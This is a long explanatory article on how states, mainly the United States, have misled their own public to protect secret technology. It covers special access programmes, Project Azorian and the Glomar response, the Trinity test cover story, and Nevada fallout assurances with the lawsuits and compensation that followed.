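# When states deceive their own public to protect secret technology, and the cost to trust

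## Silence, refusal to comment and false cover stories

Governments keep much of their military and intelligence technology secret, usually without lying. A defence ministry that declines to publish a missile's range, for example, has said nothing false. In a smaller number of cases, officials have given their own citizens a false account to hide a weapon, an aircraft, a laboratory or a surveillance system. The documented cases run from the first nuclear test, in July 1945, to an episode involving a laser at El Paso, Texas, in February 2026. Most are American, largely because the United States has declassified more of its files than most countries and lets citizens sue for the release of others. The main target was usually a foreign adversary, but its analysts read the same newspapers as the public, so both got the same story.

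### Four ways to keep a secret

An official with a secret to keep can say nothing, refuse to confirm or deny it, say something true but misleading, or say something false. These have quite different effects on the listener, though people tend to call all of them lying once the secret comes out.

Silence works best when outsiders do not suspect that a secret exists, because then no journalist requests the file and no legislator raises it at a hearing. Legal scholars call this a deep secret. The United States' plans for nuclear war are an ordinary secret, since the public knows that they exist but not what they contain. An aircraft that nobody outside the programme has heard of is a deep secret until outsiders see it.

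When asked about a secret technology, officials can reply that they will neither confirm nor deny that it exists. This withholds the truth without stating a falsehood, but it conceals something only if officials use it every time. From 1958 the US Navy refused to say whether any particular ship carried nuclear weapons, even when the ship carried none. If it had denied having weapons on those ships, its refusal to comment on the others would have revealed to the Soviet Union which ships were carrying them. The National Security Agency, the US eavesdropping service, advised its contractors to answer "no comment" and then report the question to their security officer, according to *Cover Stories*, a 1992 item in the Federation of American Scientists' secrecy bulletin, edited by Steven Aftergood. Some classified programmes also had to keep a secret telephone number, the "Hello Line", on which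 staff greeted callers without naming the company.

Misleading people with a true statement takes more skill. For example, a secret jet might crash and the air force might announce, correctly, that it has lost no F-15, leading listeners to conclude that none of its aircraft had crashed. The air force can later point out that it said nothing false, though philosophers disagree over whether that makes the act any better than a lie.

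A state may also lie outright. Disinformation is false material that its makers know to be false and spread to mislead. A cover story is a narrower case, a false but plausible account, prepared in advance, of what a secret programme, object or person is doing. It may have companies, paperwork and real equipment behind it. Unlike a refusal to comment, which leaves people aware that they lack an answer, a good cover story satisfies them that they have one, so they stop asking.

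### How a special access programme works

In the United States, many of the military programmes most likely to need a cover story are special access programmes, which are classified programmes with stricter access rules than their classification level alone requires. Ordinarily, a person with a Secret or Top Secret clearance may read material at that level if they need it for their job. Under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), the Pentagon adds special access controls when the threat to particular information is exceptional and ordinary protection is not enough, or when a statute requires them.

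Entry then depends on being listed in what the Department of Defense (1995) called the access roster, a record of everyone briefed into a programme. The department now wants all such records in one central repository. Its *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) requires a candidate to have a nomination from someone already inside, the right clearance, and a finding that he or she needs the information and will contribute to the work. The candidate must also accept the possibility of a random polygraph test and sign a non-disclosure agreement. A general with a Top Secret clearance who is not on the list has no right to learn what the programme does, and may have no right to know that it exists.

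An office that wants this protection for a new technology opens a project and has 45 days to submit a plan. In the plan, the office describes in plain language what needs protecting, explains why ordinary controls are not enough, and sets out when the protection should end. If officials reach no decision within 210 days, the project lapses unless they have a waiver. The office must also propose whether the Pentagon will admit that the programme exists. That choice and a further step the Secretary of Defense can take determine who may know about it.

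| Type of programme | Does the Pentagon admit that it exists? | Who in Congress may have access |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | Yes, but the details are secret | Members of the defence committees, members of the intelligence committees if the programme concerns intelligence, and a few cleared staff |
| Unacknowledged | No | The same people |
| Waived (an unacknowledged programme exempt from normal reporting) | No | The chair, the senior minority member, the staff directors and one security manager of each committee responsible |

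Congress wrote the basic rules for reporting on special access programmes in 1987. Under the U.S. Code's *Special access programs*, as it stood in August 2026, the Secretary of Defense must send a report to the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses by 1 March each year. The report briefly describes every special access programme in the budget and gives its milestones, past cost and expected cost. No programme may begin until the committees have had 30 days' notice. The secretary may omit an item, case by case, after deciding that including it would harm national security, but must still give the item and the reasons for omitting it to the chair and senior minority member of each committee. For a programme with no intelligence role, that comes to about a dozen of the 535 members of Congress.

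In December 2021 Congress added a broader rule. The U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures* bars the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence from doing anything that limits the defence committees' access to classified programmes within their jurisdiction, including special access programmes. But the Pentagon kept its waived category in the 2024 instruction, and Congress left the older waiver power in place. It is unclear how the rule and the waiver power fit together.

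In practice, access is more limited than the table suggests. Each party on a committee may have one professional staff member with access to all the committee's non-waived programmes, and a legislator's personal staff may have none. Under Department of Defense policy, contractors, who do much of the work, may not give programme material to Congress without permission from the Pentagon's central special access office. The department's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) requires anyone reporting fraud in such a programme to use channels provided by the special access offices instead of the ordinary hotlines, but does not require a manager's approval first.

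Inside Defense, a trade publication, reported that the Pentagon has been known to make programmes secret to avoid oversight rules. It named James Woolsey, Navy under secretary in the Carter administration, as an official who often sought secret status for acquisitions for such reasons. The Pentagon's senior oversight committee must now review every waived programme each year and consider whether it still needs that status. This is a real check, but an internal one, and a legislator who doubts an official account still depends heavily on what people inside the programme choose to disclose.

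### What security officials have written about cover stories

Silence is not always enough to hide an unacknowledged programme, because people may ask about its factory, payroll or test range. In May 1992 the Pentagon circulated a draft rulebook for contractors, the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Supplement to the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (1992). The draft, in a passage printed by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed contractors to establish cover stories to protect unacknowledged programmes from people without a need to know. A cover story "must be believable" and could not reveal anything about the true nature of the contract.

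Both conditions make practical sense, because a story that nobody believes draws attention to the programme and one that borrows too much from the truth gives it away. They also mean that the better a contractor follows the rule, the less likely outsiders are to notice the deception. Aftergood concluded in his bulletin that the policy casts "a shade of doubt on all public statements" from the department. He gave no figure for how often contractors told such stories, so the bulletin doesn't show how much doubt is warranted.

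The passage also comes from a draft, which the Pentagon planned to rewrite later that year. It is good evidence of what security officials thought acceptable in 1992, but weaker evidence of a binding rule. Later official language is vaguer. In guidance for all its special access programmes, the Department of Defense (2004) listed "OPSEC cover techniques" among the things a programme may have to use. OPSEC, or operations security, means denying an adversary small clues that could together reveal a secret. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) still listed "cover" as a possible security measure, alongside polygraphs.

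The Department of Defense's 2025 manual requires a plan for the loss of any special access capability that is in the field or under operational test. The plan must cover the control of public information and the distribution of video and images. If a secret aircraft crashes, someone should therefore already have considered what the public will hear. The plan could direct the press office to say nothing rather than give a false account.

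### Project Azorian

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is not bound by the Pentagon's manuals, but its Project Azorian shows how much work a believable cover story can take. In March 1968 the Soviet submarine K-129, which carried nuclear missiles, sank in the North Pacific with all its crew, in water more than 16,000 feet (about 5,000 metres) deep. The Soviet navy searched for the wreck without success, but the US Navy found it, and the CIA set out to raise the submarine for its missiles, code equipment and documents. The CIA needed a ship unlike any yet built, about 600 feet long, with a pool in the middle of the hull through which the crew could lower a giant claw on a string of steel pipe.

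The agency could not hide such a ship, so it hid the ship's purpose. Its cover story was that the billionaire Howard Hughes was going into deep-sea mining and would use the ship to gather manganese nodules, lumps of metal ore that lie on the ocean floor. A CIA history, released in redacted form in 2010, explains why Hughes was suitable. He had the money and no outside shareholders to answer to. He was habitually secretive, and the press already printed so many strange stories about him that one more would hardly stand out. The nodules were also real, and other companies really were looking into mining them.

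A Pennsylvania shipyard launched the Hughes Glomar Explorer in full public view in November 1972. "Glomar" came from Global Marine, the firm that designed and operated the ship. The CIA had used physical props for cover stories before. In 1959 it sent U-2 spy planes to Britain partly to support a story about weather sampling, according to Richelson's commentary in *The Secret History of the U-2 — and Area 51* (2013).

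The ship reached the site in July 1974. Soviet vessels came close to watch but did not interfere. During the lift in early August, part of the claw broke, and most of the submarine fell back to the seabed. The CIA recovered a forward section about 38 feet long, containing the bodies of six sailors, whom the crew buried at sea.

The cover story was meant for the Soviet Union, but many other people believed it too. Reporters described the Hughes mining venture as fact. Mining companies saw a rich competitor apparently moving ahead of them, and diplomats at the United Nations were then negotiating over who should own the minerals of the seabed. These people had no part in the contest between Washington and Moscow, and some of them weighed business or policy decisions using false information. It is hard to say how much money was spent because of the story.

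The secret came out through a burglary at a Hughes office in Los Angeles in June 1974. Officials feared that the thieves had taken a paper describing the project. The press learned of the affair, and on 7 February 1975 the *Los Angeles Times* printed an early and partly mistaken version. CIA director William Colby appealed to editors one by one and persuaded most to hold the story, including those at *The New York Times*, where Seymour Hersh had been pursuing it for about a year. The columnist Jack Anderson refused and broadcast it on 18 March.

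President Gerald Ford and his advisers met the next day to decide what to say. James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense, warned that people would take "no comment" as confirmation. Colby still wanted silence, because an American admission in the U-2 affair of 1960 had put the Soviet leadership under pressure to respond, and he did not want to repeat that. Ford sided with Colby. Schlesinger and Colby both had a point, since the public already knew roughly what had happened, but an official admission would still have changed how Moscow had to respond. The government abandoned its plan for a second attempt on the wreck.

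### How the Glomar response reached the courts

Harriet Phillippi, a journalist, then asked the CIA for its records of the effort to keep the story out of the press. She used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. Releasing the records would have confirmed the agency's part in the affair, and so would refusing to release them, because a refusal would have shown that they existed. Denying that they existed would have been a lie in a legal proceeding. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that it had any such records.

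In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington did not rule out the CIA's refusal to confirm or deny that it had the records, but it objected to how the agency had defended that answer. The CIA had given its reasons to the trial judge in secret. The appeals court required it to first explain itself publicly, in as much detail as it could, so that Phillippi could contest the explanation. The trial judge could consider secret evidence only after that. The agency later dropped the answer in Phillippi's case and released some documents, but this kind of reply remained in use, and lawyers named it the Glomar response after the ship.

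The Glomar response is now used well beyond submarines. In 2018 New York's highest court allowed the city's police department to give it to two Muslim men who had asked whether the department held surveillance records on them. Judges sometimes reject it, however. When the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, requested records on drone strikes, the CIA would not confirm that it had any interest in the subject. In 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected that answer because the president and other senior officials had already spoken publicly about the strikes. An agency can therefore lose the protection when its own government's officials discuss a subject in public, but it does not normally lose it because a newspaper has printed the facts.

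### Legal limits and their gaps

No general American statute forbids officials to deceive the public, though narrower limits exist. The main federal law on false statements makes it a crime to lie to the government, and a citizen can go to prison for misleading an FBI agent. An official who issues a false press release does not break that law, because the statement is made to the public.

President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) opens with the principle that "the American people be informed of the activities of their Government". Section 1.7 forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. The ban covers the reasons for keeping a fact secret, but not what officials may say to protect a fact classified for a proper reason, as most cover stories do. The order also expressly allows agencies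 to refuse to confirm or deny that records exist if their existence is itself classified. The Pentagon still relied on the order for its special access rules in January 2025, but a president can revise or revoke it without asking Congress.

Congress has legislated more directly about covert action, meaning activity to influence conditions abroad in which the government intends to hide its own role. Since 1991 it has prohibited any covert action intended to "influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". Some cover stories told to Americans fall outside this ban, because the definition of covert action excludes activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence, as well as traditional measures to keep government programmes secure. Had Azorian come later, it would have been exempt as an intelligence operation, and a false story about a new aircraft would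 probably be exempt as programme security. The ban also applies only to intended influence, so an agency can argue that it meant to fool Moscow and that the effect on American readers was incidental.

A separate statute bars the Pentagon from spending money on publicity or propaganda inside the United States unless Congress has authorised it. Congress's auditors have long interpreted such bans to cover material that hides its government origin. The ban might therefore apply to a planted news article, but it applies less clearly to an officer who gives a false answer under his or her own name.

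In 1986 Congress allowed law enforcement agencies to treat a few especially sensitive kinds of record as outside the Freedom of Information Act. An agency could then tell a requester that it had no records "responsive" to the request, which was technically accurate but gave most readers the impression that no records existed. In 2011 the Justice Department proposed a regulation telling agencies to respond as if the excluded records did not exist, but withdrew the wording after protests. It has since advised agencies to include a standard notice in every reply, explaining that the law excludes some records and that the notice does not indicate whether any exist. Like the Navy's old method, this gives everyone the same statement so that it reveals nothing about a particular case.

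In *Islamic Shura Council v. FBI*, the government misled a judge and argued that national security had required it to. Muslim organisations and community leaders in southern California had asked the FBI for its surveillance records on them, and sued when they received very little. Government lawyers led the trial judge, Cormac Carney, to believe that the FBI had found only a limited number of relevant documents, when it had found more. In 2011 Carney wrote that the government "cannot, under any circumstance, affirmatively mislead the Court", although he also concluded that the plaintiffs were not entitled to the additional material.

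Carney's language is about as strong as a judge can make it, but a trial court's ruling binds no other court. He also ordered the government to pay part of the plaintiffs' legal fees as a penalty. In 2013 the appeals court reversed that order because the plaintiffs had asked for the penalty too late, after Carney had ruled on the government's conduct. The appeals court did not decide whether the government had deserved a penalty.

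## Nuclear weapons tests: a false explosion report and assurances about fallout

At dawn on 16 July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, exploded a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert. The test, called Trinity, released about as much energy as 21,000 tons of TNT. Its planners knew that people for many miles around would see or hear it, so they began preparing a cover story two months beforehand. From 1951 the government tested bombs openly in Nevada, but it made doubtful statements about fallout, the radioactive dust that the explosions scattered over farms and towns.

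### The Trinity test

William L. Laurence, a science reporter for *The New York Times*, wrote the cover story. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had brought him in to draft articles and official statements. Nobody knew how large the explosion would be, so Laurence prepared several versions. The historian Wellerstein (2011) published them from the archives in *Trinity test press releases (May 1945)*. In the mildest, Form A, nobody was killed or injured. Form C included a list of the dead, so Laurence was in effect announcing his own death, since he was due to attend the test. Form D admitted serious damage to nearby communities.

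The army needed only the mildest version of its false report. Trinity Remembered's *Official Statement* reproduces the text, in which the commander of the Alamogordo air base announced that a "remotely located ammunition magazine" had exploded without killing or injuring anyone. He said the weather might affect the contents of "gas shells" broken open by the blast, so the army might temporarily move a few civilians from their homes. The *Clovis News-Journal*, a New Mexico newspaper, was among those that printed the story, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists had designed the bomb.

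There were no gas shells, but the army did have an evacuation plan. Two of the project's scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, had forecast that radioactive dust could fall on towns near the site. Declassified records collected by the National Security Archive (2024), a research group in Washington, show that when the project doctor James Nolan brought Groves a safety plan, Groves asked whether he was a "Hearst propagandist", after the newspaper chain. Groves feared that an evacuation would attract reporters, but he eventually accepted the plan, partly to avoid legal trouble. On the day of the test, 144 soldiers stood by with vehicles, tents and enough food for 450 people for two days. If they had evacuated a town, the cover story would have hidden the real danger from its residents.

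They never had to decide, but they came close. Arthur Breslow, who was measuring radiation along the cloud's path, had to drive through the dust to reach another radio after his own failed. He had forgotten his respirator, so he closed the car windows and breathed through a slice of bread. Readings then fell, and by early afternoon the soldiers had orders to stand down. A few days later Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, told Groves that the dust had been "potentially a very serious hazard" over a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He advised holding any later test where nobody lived within 150 miles, and wrote privately to Nolan that this one had been "a narrow escape".

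The planners had overlooked some of the people closest to the danger, including the Ratliffs, two grandparents and their grandson who lived on a ranch near what the monitors called Hot Canyon. Mr Ratliff later recalled that the ground and fence posts looked frosted for several days. Louis Hempelmann, who directed health work at Los Alamos, estimated that the family received 47 roentgens (a unit of exposure to X-rays and gamma rays) in two weeks. His own limit for that period was 1.4. His staff visited the family repeatedly and sampled their drinking water, but apparently never mentioned a risk to their health. Years afterwards, Hempelmann said that a few people had probably received too much radiation but that neither side could prove it, "so we just assumed we got away with it."

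The story about the ammunition magazine lasted three weeks, until the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and announced that it had an atomic weapon. According to Business Insider, the *El Paso Herald-Post* admitted on 31 August that the army's statement had fooled it. Few people would object to hiding the bomb from Japan in July 1945, but that reason for secrecy had gone by the autumn, when Hempelmann's staff were still visiting the Ratliffs without telling them why their ranch was of interest.

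### How fallout reached people

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, took over the bomb programme in 1947. In 1950 President Harry Truman approved a test site in the Nevada desert, northwest of Las Vegas. The AEC had been testing in the Pacific, but Nevada was closer to its laboratories, and the Korean War had made the Pacific range less secure. Between 1951 and 1962 the AEC exploded about a hundred devices in the open air at the Nevada site.

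Local fallout depends heavily on how high above the ground a bomb explodes. If the fireball touches the ground, it draws up soil, which becomes radioactive and starts to fall again at once. The heaviest grains land near the site, while the wind carries finer dust for hundreds of miles. Rain can wash the dust out of a passing cloud, leaving a heavily contaminated patch far from the test with little contamination on either side. Bombs exploded high in the air left far less fallout nearby, but the AEC fired many of its Nevada devices from towers 300 feet tall or less.

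Fallout dust exposes people nearby to gamma rays, and grains left on the skin can burn it. Radioactive material can also enter the body. Iodine-131, one of the most important substances in fresh fallout, loses half its radioactivity every eight days. It settles on pasture, cows eat the grass, and some of the iodine passes into their milk within a day or two. The thyroid, a gland in the neck that needs iodine to make hormones, stores the radioactive form as it does the ordinary one. Children tend to receive the largest doses because they drink more milk and have smaller thyroids.

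This route is fairly easy to block. Farmers can give their cows stored feed for a few weeks, or dairies can turn the milk into cheese and keep it until most of the iodine has decayed. Families can use powdered milk. But people need to be warned before they can take these steps.

### Public booklets and internal records

Before the tests of spring 1955, the Atomic Energy Commission distributed thousands of copies of a booklet, *Atomic Test Effects in the Nevada Test Site Region* (1955), to people near the site through schools, post offices and motels. It advised them, "Your best action is not to be worried about fall-out," and said monitors would tell them if they needed to do anything. It also said the 31 tests so far had hurt no one outside the site. The booklet gave useful information, such as how radiation burns occur and why washing helps, but did not mention cancer, leukaemia or contaminated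 milk.

A year earlier, an internal AEC committee had given a less reassuring account of the same tests. Judge Bruce Jenkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah quoted it at length in *Allen v. United States* (1984), the main lawsuit over cancer near the site. The committee listed eleven tests from 1951 to 1953 that had presented "a significant hazard" to animals and people through skin burns and gamma radiation. It found that the AEC had not adequately informed the public of the hazard it was asking people to accept.

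The committee also described how the AEC had planned to announce the fallout level after every shot in the spring 1953 series. After the second shot, early readings at Lincoln Mine, a small settlement in Nevada, came close to the maximum permissible level. Officials dropped the plan, and their statements for the rest of the series contained only reassurances. That decision is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of the science. The AEC did publish figures in a later report to Congress, too late for anyone to use them in deciding whether to stay indoors.

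The Atomic Energy Commission replaced the yellow booklet with a longer green one, *Atomic tests in Nevada* (1957). In January of that year, one official had written to a superior that "we cannot again avoid realistic discussion of the hazard", which suggests that some people inside the agency thought the earlier material had avoided it. The new booklet mentioned leukaemia and cancer as possible effects of high doses, but described local fallout as low. The U.S. District Court for the District of Utah compared it with a safety manual that a contractor gave its workers at the test site that year.

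| Subject | Public booklet, 1957 | Workers' manual, 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| Small doses | The body repairs the effects almost as fast as they occur | Nobody has proved that living tissue tolerates any dose, so keep exposure as small as possible |
| Length of life | Some evidence of shortening, but little knowledge of how much radiation it takes | Shortening of life is becoming established as a general effect |
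| Radioactive material inside the body | A short passage on strontium-90, with "very low" amounts in milk | More serious than external radiation, because nobody can remove all of it |
| What to do | Wait for advice from the monitors | Take personal responsibility, scrub the skin with soap, and wash clothes three times in hot detergent |

Some of the difference is reasonable, because the workers went closer to the explosions and needed more detailed instructions. But residents could have followed the advice on washing at almost no cost, since the manual recommended an ordinary supermarket brand of washing powder.

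### Shot Harry

The AEC exploded the device called Harry from a 300-foot tower at 5:05 a.m. on 19 May 1953. It released about 32 kilotons, and the heaviest part of the cloud drifted towards St. George, Utah. Frank Butrico, the AEC's monitor in the town, had no warning until his instruments detected the cloud at 8:50. By about 9:30 the reading was off the scale, above 350 milliroentgens (thousandths of a roentgen) an hour. Workers in the atomic programme were normally allowed 300 milliroentgens a week.

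Butrico telephoned William Johnson, a radiation safety official at the test site, who told him to check the instrument and wait. When Butrico called again, Johnson talked about washing cars and using radio or television to get people indoors. Neither man had a plan for doing this, and Butrico did not know whether St. George had a radio station. The mayor arranged an announcement through a station in Cedar City, which probably went out at about 10:15. Most people were indoors by 10:30, after the worst of the fallout had been coming down for an hour or more. No monitor was on hand to warn the smaller towns farther east.

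At about noon Butrico told Johnson that his own hair was giving high readings. He showered several times and, on advice from the test site, bought new clothes and threw the old ones away. Nobody suggested that the residents do the same. Butrico agreed at the trial that people who were outdoors that morning would have received the same exposure as he had. He testified that, in retrospect, what was good enough for him should have been good enough for the town. He also doubted that a second announcement would have worked, because many people had missed the first.

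The monitors decided against taking a number of milk samples in St. George because they did not want to alarm people. When they did test milk in this period, they heated it to ash, which drove off much of the iodine they should have been looking for. In 1962 Arthur Wolff of the US Public Health Service calculated that milk from the Cedar City area in May 1953 would have contained about as much iodine as milk near Windscale, the British reactor that caught fire in 1957. British officials tested milk for nearly two months after that fire, whereas the Nevada site's off-site staff had all left within five days of the last shot of the 1953 series.

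The AEC later re-enacted the morning in a film that it showed in towns near the site. In the film, a radio announcer tells residents to take shelter and assures them there is no danger. The narrator says the AEC took the precaution only because it "doesn't take chances on safety".

### Advance warnings for film makers

Photographic companies noticed the fallout before most of the public did, because a few radioactive specks in a cardboard box can fog unexposed film. After the Trinity test, Eastman Kodak traced spots on its X-ray film to packaging from an Indiana mill more than a thousand miles from the test site. The mill had used contaminated river water. In January 1951, radioactive snow from one of the first Nevada tests fell on Rochester, New York, where Kodak had its main factory. The industry complained and raised the possibility of suing, and the AEC agreed to tell film manufacturers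 about coming tests and where fallout was likely to go.

At a Senate hearing in 1997, Senator Tom Harkin found it odd that the government had warned Kodak about its film but not the public about its milk. The comparison is fair, but film reacts to far less radiation than the AEC considered harmful to people, so the warnings do not prove that officials secretly thought the milk was dangerous. They do show that the AEC could forecast fallout across the country and share the forecast privately when somebody had a strong enough reason to ask. Readers of the yellow booklet learned only that slight fallout could disturb the photographic industry and that announcing tests helped prevent this.

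### The Utah sheep

During the AEC's spring 1953 tests, ranchers had 11,710 sheep on the range up to 160 miles north and east of the site. That spring and summer, 1,420 ewes and 2,970 lambs died. Some of the survivors had sores that looked to the first veterinarians like radiation burns. In January 1954 the AEC announced that it was "evident" that the tests had not been responsible. The Public Health Service endorsed the report, but Utah's health department reviewed it without endorsing it.

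The sheep owners sued. In the first judgment, *Bulloch v. United States* (1956), Judge Sherman Christensen found that the AEC had given the herders no warning and had not even tried to learn where the sheep were. But the AEC's experts testified that the animals could not have received enough radiation to hurt them, and attributed the deaths to cold, poor feeding and disease. Two of the three veterinarians who had first suspected radiation had since questioned their own diagnosis. The herders, dogs and horses in the same area seemed unharmed. Christensen ruled for the government, and the owners did not appeal.

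Congressional hearings in 1979 revealed documents that the judge had not seen, and the sheep owners returned to his court. In *Bulloch v. United States*, Christensen (1982) concluded that the government had committed fraud on his court 26 years earlier. The most important document described experiments at Hanford, the AEC's plutonium works in Washington State, in which Leo Bustad had fed iodine-131 to pregnant ewes. In a group given a high daily dose for 15 months, four of nine lambs were stillborn and the other five weighed about half as much as normal lambs. A Public Health Service veterinarian had described the Utah lambs similarly: many born dead, about half the usual size, and too weak to stand. Yet the published AEC investigation contained Bustad's statement that the Utah sheep showed no sign of the damage seen in his experimental animals, and his lamb study appeared only in a footnote.

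Christensen also found that the government had pressured witnesses. Bernard Trum, an army veterinarian helping with the defence, sent his colleague Robert Thompsett a "model letter" withdrawing Thompsett's opinion that radiation had contributed to the deaths. Thompsett signed it with minor changes. The owners' lawyers had formally asked whether anyone in the investigation disagreed with its report, and the government replied that it knew of nobody who "now" disagreed. This wording led the lawyers to think their best witnesses had changed sides, although one of those witnesses, Robert Veenstra, still told the court that radiation had played a part.

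In 1985 the federal appeals court in Denver reversed the ruling by five votes to two. Writing for the majority in *Bulloch v. United States*, Seth (1985) said that the owners had been able to see all the important data before the first trial and had chosen what to use. The Hanford ewes had developed damaged thyroids and the Utah ewes had not, so the experts had good reason to give little weight to the resemblance between the lambs. The witnesses whom the owners accused of hiding evidence had denied under oath that they had done so or been pressed to. In any case, the majority held, withholding documents from an opponent is not fraud on the court, which requires an attempt to corrupt the court itself. Judge Monroe McKay dissented, arguing that the trial judge had watched the witnesses testify twice and was better placed to decide whom to believe.

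No legal finding of fraud in the sheep case therefore survives. The model letter and the lamb study are real, and the judges disagreed mainly about how to interpret them. No court held a second trial on what killed the sheep. Seth's argument about the thyroids is serious, but it would have been easier to test in 1956 if the lamb study had been openly discussed.

### Allen v. United States

The human cases took longer. In 1979 nearly 1,200 people sued over about 500 deaths and injuries, mostly from cancer and leukaemia. A federal task force looking for a compromise agreed unanimously that fallout had probably caused a small number of illnesses or deaths, and that the government should accept responsibility for them. According to the journalist Susan Stranaham, the White House disbanded the task force. The case went to trial in Salt Lake City in September 1982.

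Jenkins chose 24 claims to try first. The main difficulty was proving causation, because a cancer caused by radiation looks like any other and may appear decades after the exposure. Jenkins therefore considered how exposed each person had been and whether the disease was of a type that radiation is known to cause. In 1984 he held that officials had negligently failed to measure how much radiation people absorbed and to warn them, writing that "there is just nothing wrong with telling the American people the truth." He ruled against the government on nine claims and for it on fourteen, leaving one undecided.

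The government appealed and won all nine. The law that allows people to sue the United States for negligence makes an exception for decisions that involve discretion, even when officials abuse that discretion. In *Allen v. United States*, Judge James Logan (1987) applied the exception to the whole safety programme. The AEC had written and approved plans for monitoring and public information, and the plaintiffs could not name any occasion when staff had failed to do what the plans required. Their case was that the government could have made better plans. Logan thought this "probably correct" but not enough to make the government liable. McKay, this time agreeing with the result, wrote that only Congress could help the victims. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1988, according to The Climate Change and Public Health Law Site's *Atomic Fallout Cases*.

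Under the appeals court's ruling, officials who decide how much to tell the public about a danger are generally immune from such suits, no matter how poor the decision. An agency can even improve its legal position by approving a plan that promises very little. The court did not find that the warnings had been adequate or the booklets accurate.

### False statements, omissions and honest mistakes

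The 1945 ammunition story was disinformation, because the people behind it knew it was false. Most of the Nevada assurances are harder to classify.

The AEC's best defence is that it was following the radiation standards of its day. It limited workers to 0.3 roentgens a week, and in 1955 it limited the public to 3.9 roentgens a year, about a quarter of what it allowed staff at the test site. It also raised some towers to 500 feet to reduce fallout and postponed shots when the wind was wrong. Scientists then knew much less about the long-term effects of low doses, and officials had to weigh those effects against the risk of falling behind the Soviet Union. They also worried that panic could hurt people. Someone who believed a few roentgens were harmless could have written much of the yellow booklet in good faith.

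That defence does not cover every claim in it. The AEC described the weekly limit as a dose "without hazard", although the expert bodies that recommended such limits had already warned of possible long-term effects. It said survivors of the atomic bombings in Japan had apparently recovered well, but did not mention that doctors were already finding leukaemia among them. It also stated that nobody outside the site had been hurt, although it had made no systematic attempt to find out. The U.S. District Court for the District of Utah found that the AEC never tried between 1951 and 1962 to measure how much radioactive material individual residents had taken into their bodies. The AEC may have sincerely believed that nobody had been hurt, but it did not have the evidence to say so.

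Officials feared how the public would react to the information, so they dropped the announcements in 1953 and passed over the milk samples. Both decisions kept the public uninformed, but neither was a false statement or an error about radiation.

In January 1994 President Bill Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments after press reports about hospital patients whom doctors had injected with plutonium in the 1940s, mostly without their knowledge. The committee reported in October 1995 that officials elsewhere in the nuclear programme had also kept some information secret to avoid embarrassment, lawsuits and damage to public support, rather than because it would have helped an enemy. Its clearest evidence was an AEC memorandum of April 1947, which ordered staff to classify documents on human experiments if they might harm public opinion or lead to legal claims.

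The committee also described a cover story about fallout research. In Project Sunshine, which began in 1953, the AEC collected bones from dead people, many of them infants, in several countries to measure strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body absorbs like calcium. It told some of the doctors who supplied the bones that it was studying natural radium. The agency was secretly investigating whether fallout was building up inside people, while its booklet for those living nearest the tests did not mention the possibility.

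Many of the studies used small amounts of radioactive material as tracers, and researchers published a good number of them openly. The committee did not find that every experiment was harmful or that all the secrecy was improper. Clinton apologised the day he received the report. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million in compensation for twelve of the people who had received injections.

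### Estimates of thyroid cancer

Congress asked for a national study of iodine-131 in a January 1983 law, but the National Cancer Institute did not publish it until 1997. Its scientists combined old fallout readings with weather records, data on where cows grazed and surveys of how much milk people drank to estimate a dose for every county in the mainland United States. The average for the roughly 160 million people alive at the time of the tests was about 2 rads to the thyroid. (A rad measures the energy that tissue absorbs, and for this purpose is close to a roentgen.) Young children received several times more. Some of the highest doses were in Idaho and Montana, hundreds of miles from the area the AEC's booklets described.

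The institute first estimated that the iodine would eventually cause between 10,000 and 75,000 cases of thyroid cancer. A later calculation gave a central estimate of 49,000, with a range from 11,300 to 212,000. The range is wide because the scientists had to reconstruct the doses from sparse measurements, and because radiation received slowly through milk may carry a different risk from radiation received quickly from an X-ray. Most patients survive thyroid cancer, and nobody can say which cases came from the tests. Even by the lowest estimate, fallout harmed thousands of people. Neither the AEC nor its critics could have counted them in 1955, because few of the cancers would have appeared by then.

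According to the National Security Archive, the institute's researchers attributed 9.7 per cent of thyroid cancers among New Mexico's 1945 population to the Trinity test, but only 0.3 per cent of all cancers. They placed more than 70 per cent of the extra cases in five counties.

### Compensation and trust

By then Congress had acted, as McKay had said only it could. In the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, it apologised to people living downwind of the Nevada site and offered $50,000 to those who had lived in certain counties during the tests and later developed certain cancers. Claimants did not have to prove that fallout had caused their disease, the problem that had occupied Jenkins for months. Uranium miners and test participants could also claim. The law left out people near Trinity, although 28 of New Mexico's 33 counties had received more fallout than some counties it covered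 elsewhere.

The programme stopped accepting claims in June 2024, after paying about $2.6 billion to some 40,000 people. The Senate had voted to extend and widen it, but the House of Representatives did not take up the bill. Congress revived the programme in July 2025 as part of a large tax and spending law. People who lived downwind can now receive $100,000, and they generally need one year's residence instead of two. The area now includes all of New Mexico, Utah and Idaho. The period for New Mexico begins in September 1944, so that it covers the Trinity test. The law also covers some communities in Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska, mostly because of nuclear waste. It leaves out Montana, despite the high iodine doses there, and most of Clark County, Nevada, which contains Las Vegas. Claims must arrive by 31 December 2027.

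The evidence on how this affected trust in the exposed towns is mostly indirect. The AEC's monitors reported in 1955 and 1957 that residents had received the booklets well and that some had asked for extra copies to hand out. The monitors were reporting on their own work, but their accounts fit other signs that many people near the site believed the AEC at first. The 1954 committee, however, described "repeated flareups of public concern" and noted that drivers did not believe assurances that fallout was harmless when officials were stopping and washing their cars. By 1956, the sheep owners were alleging a cover-up in court.

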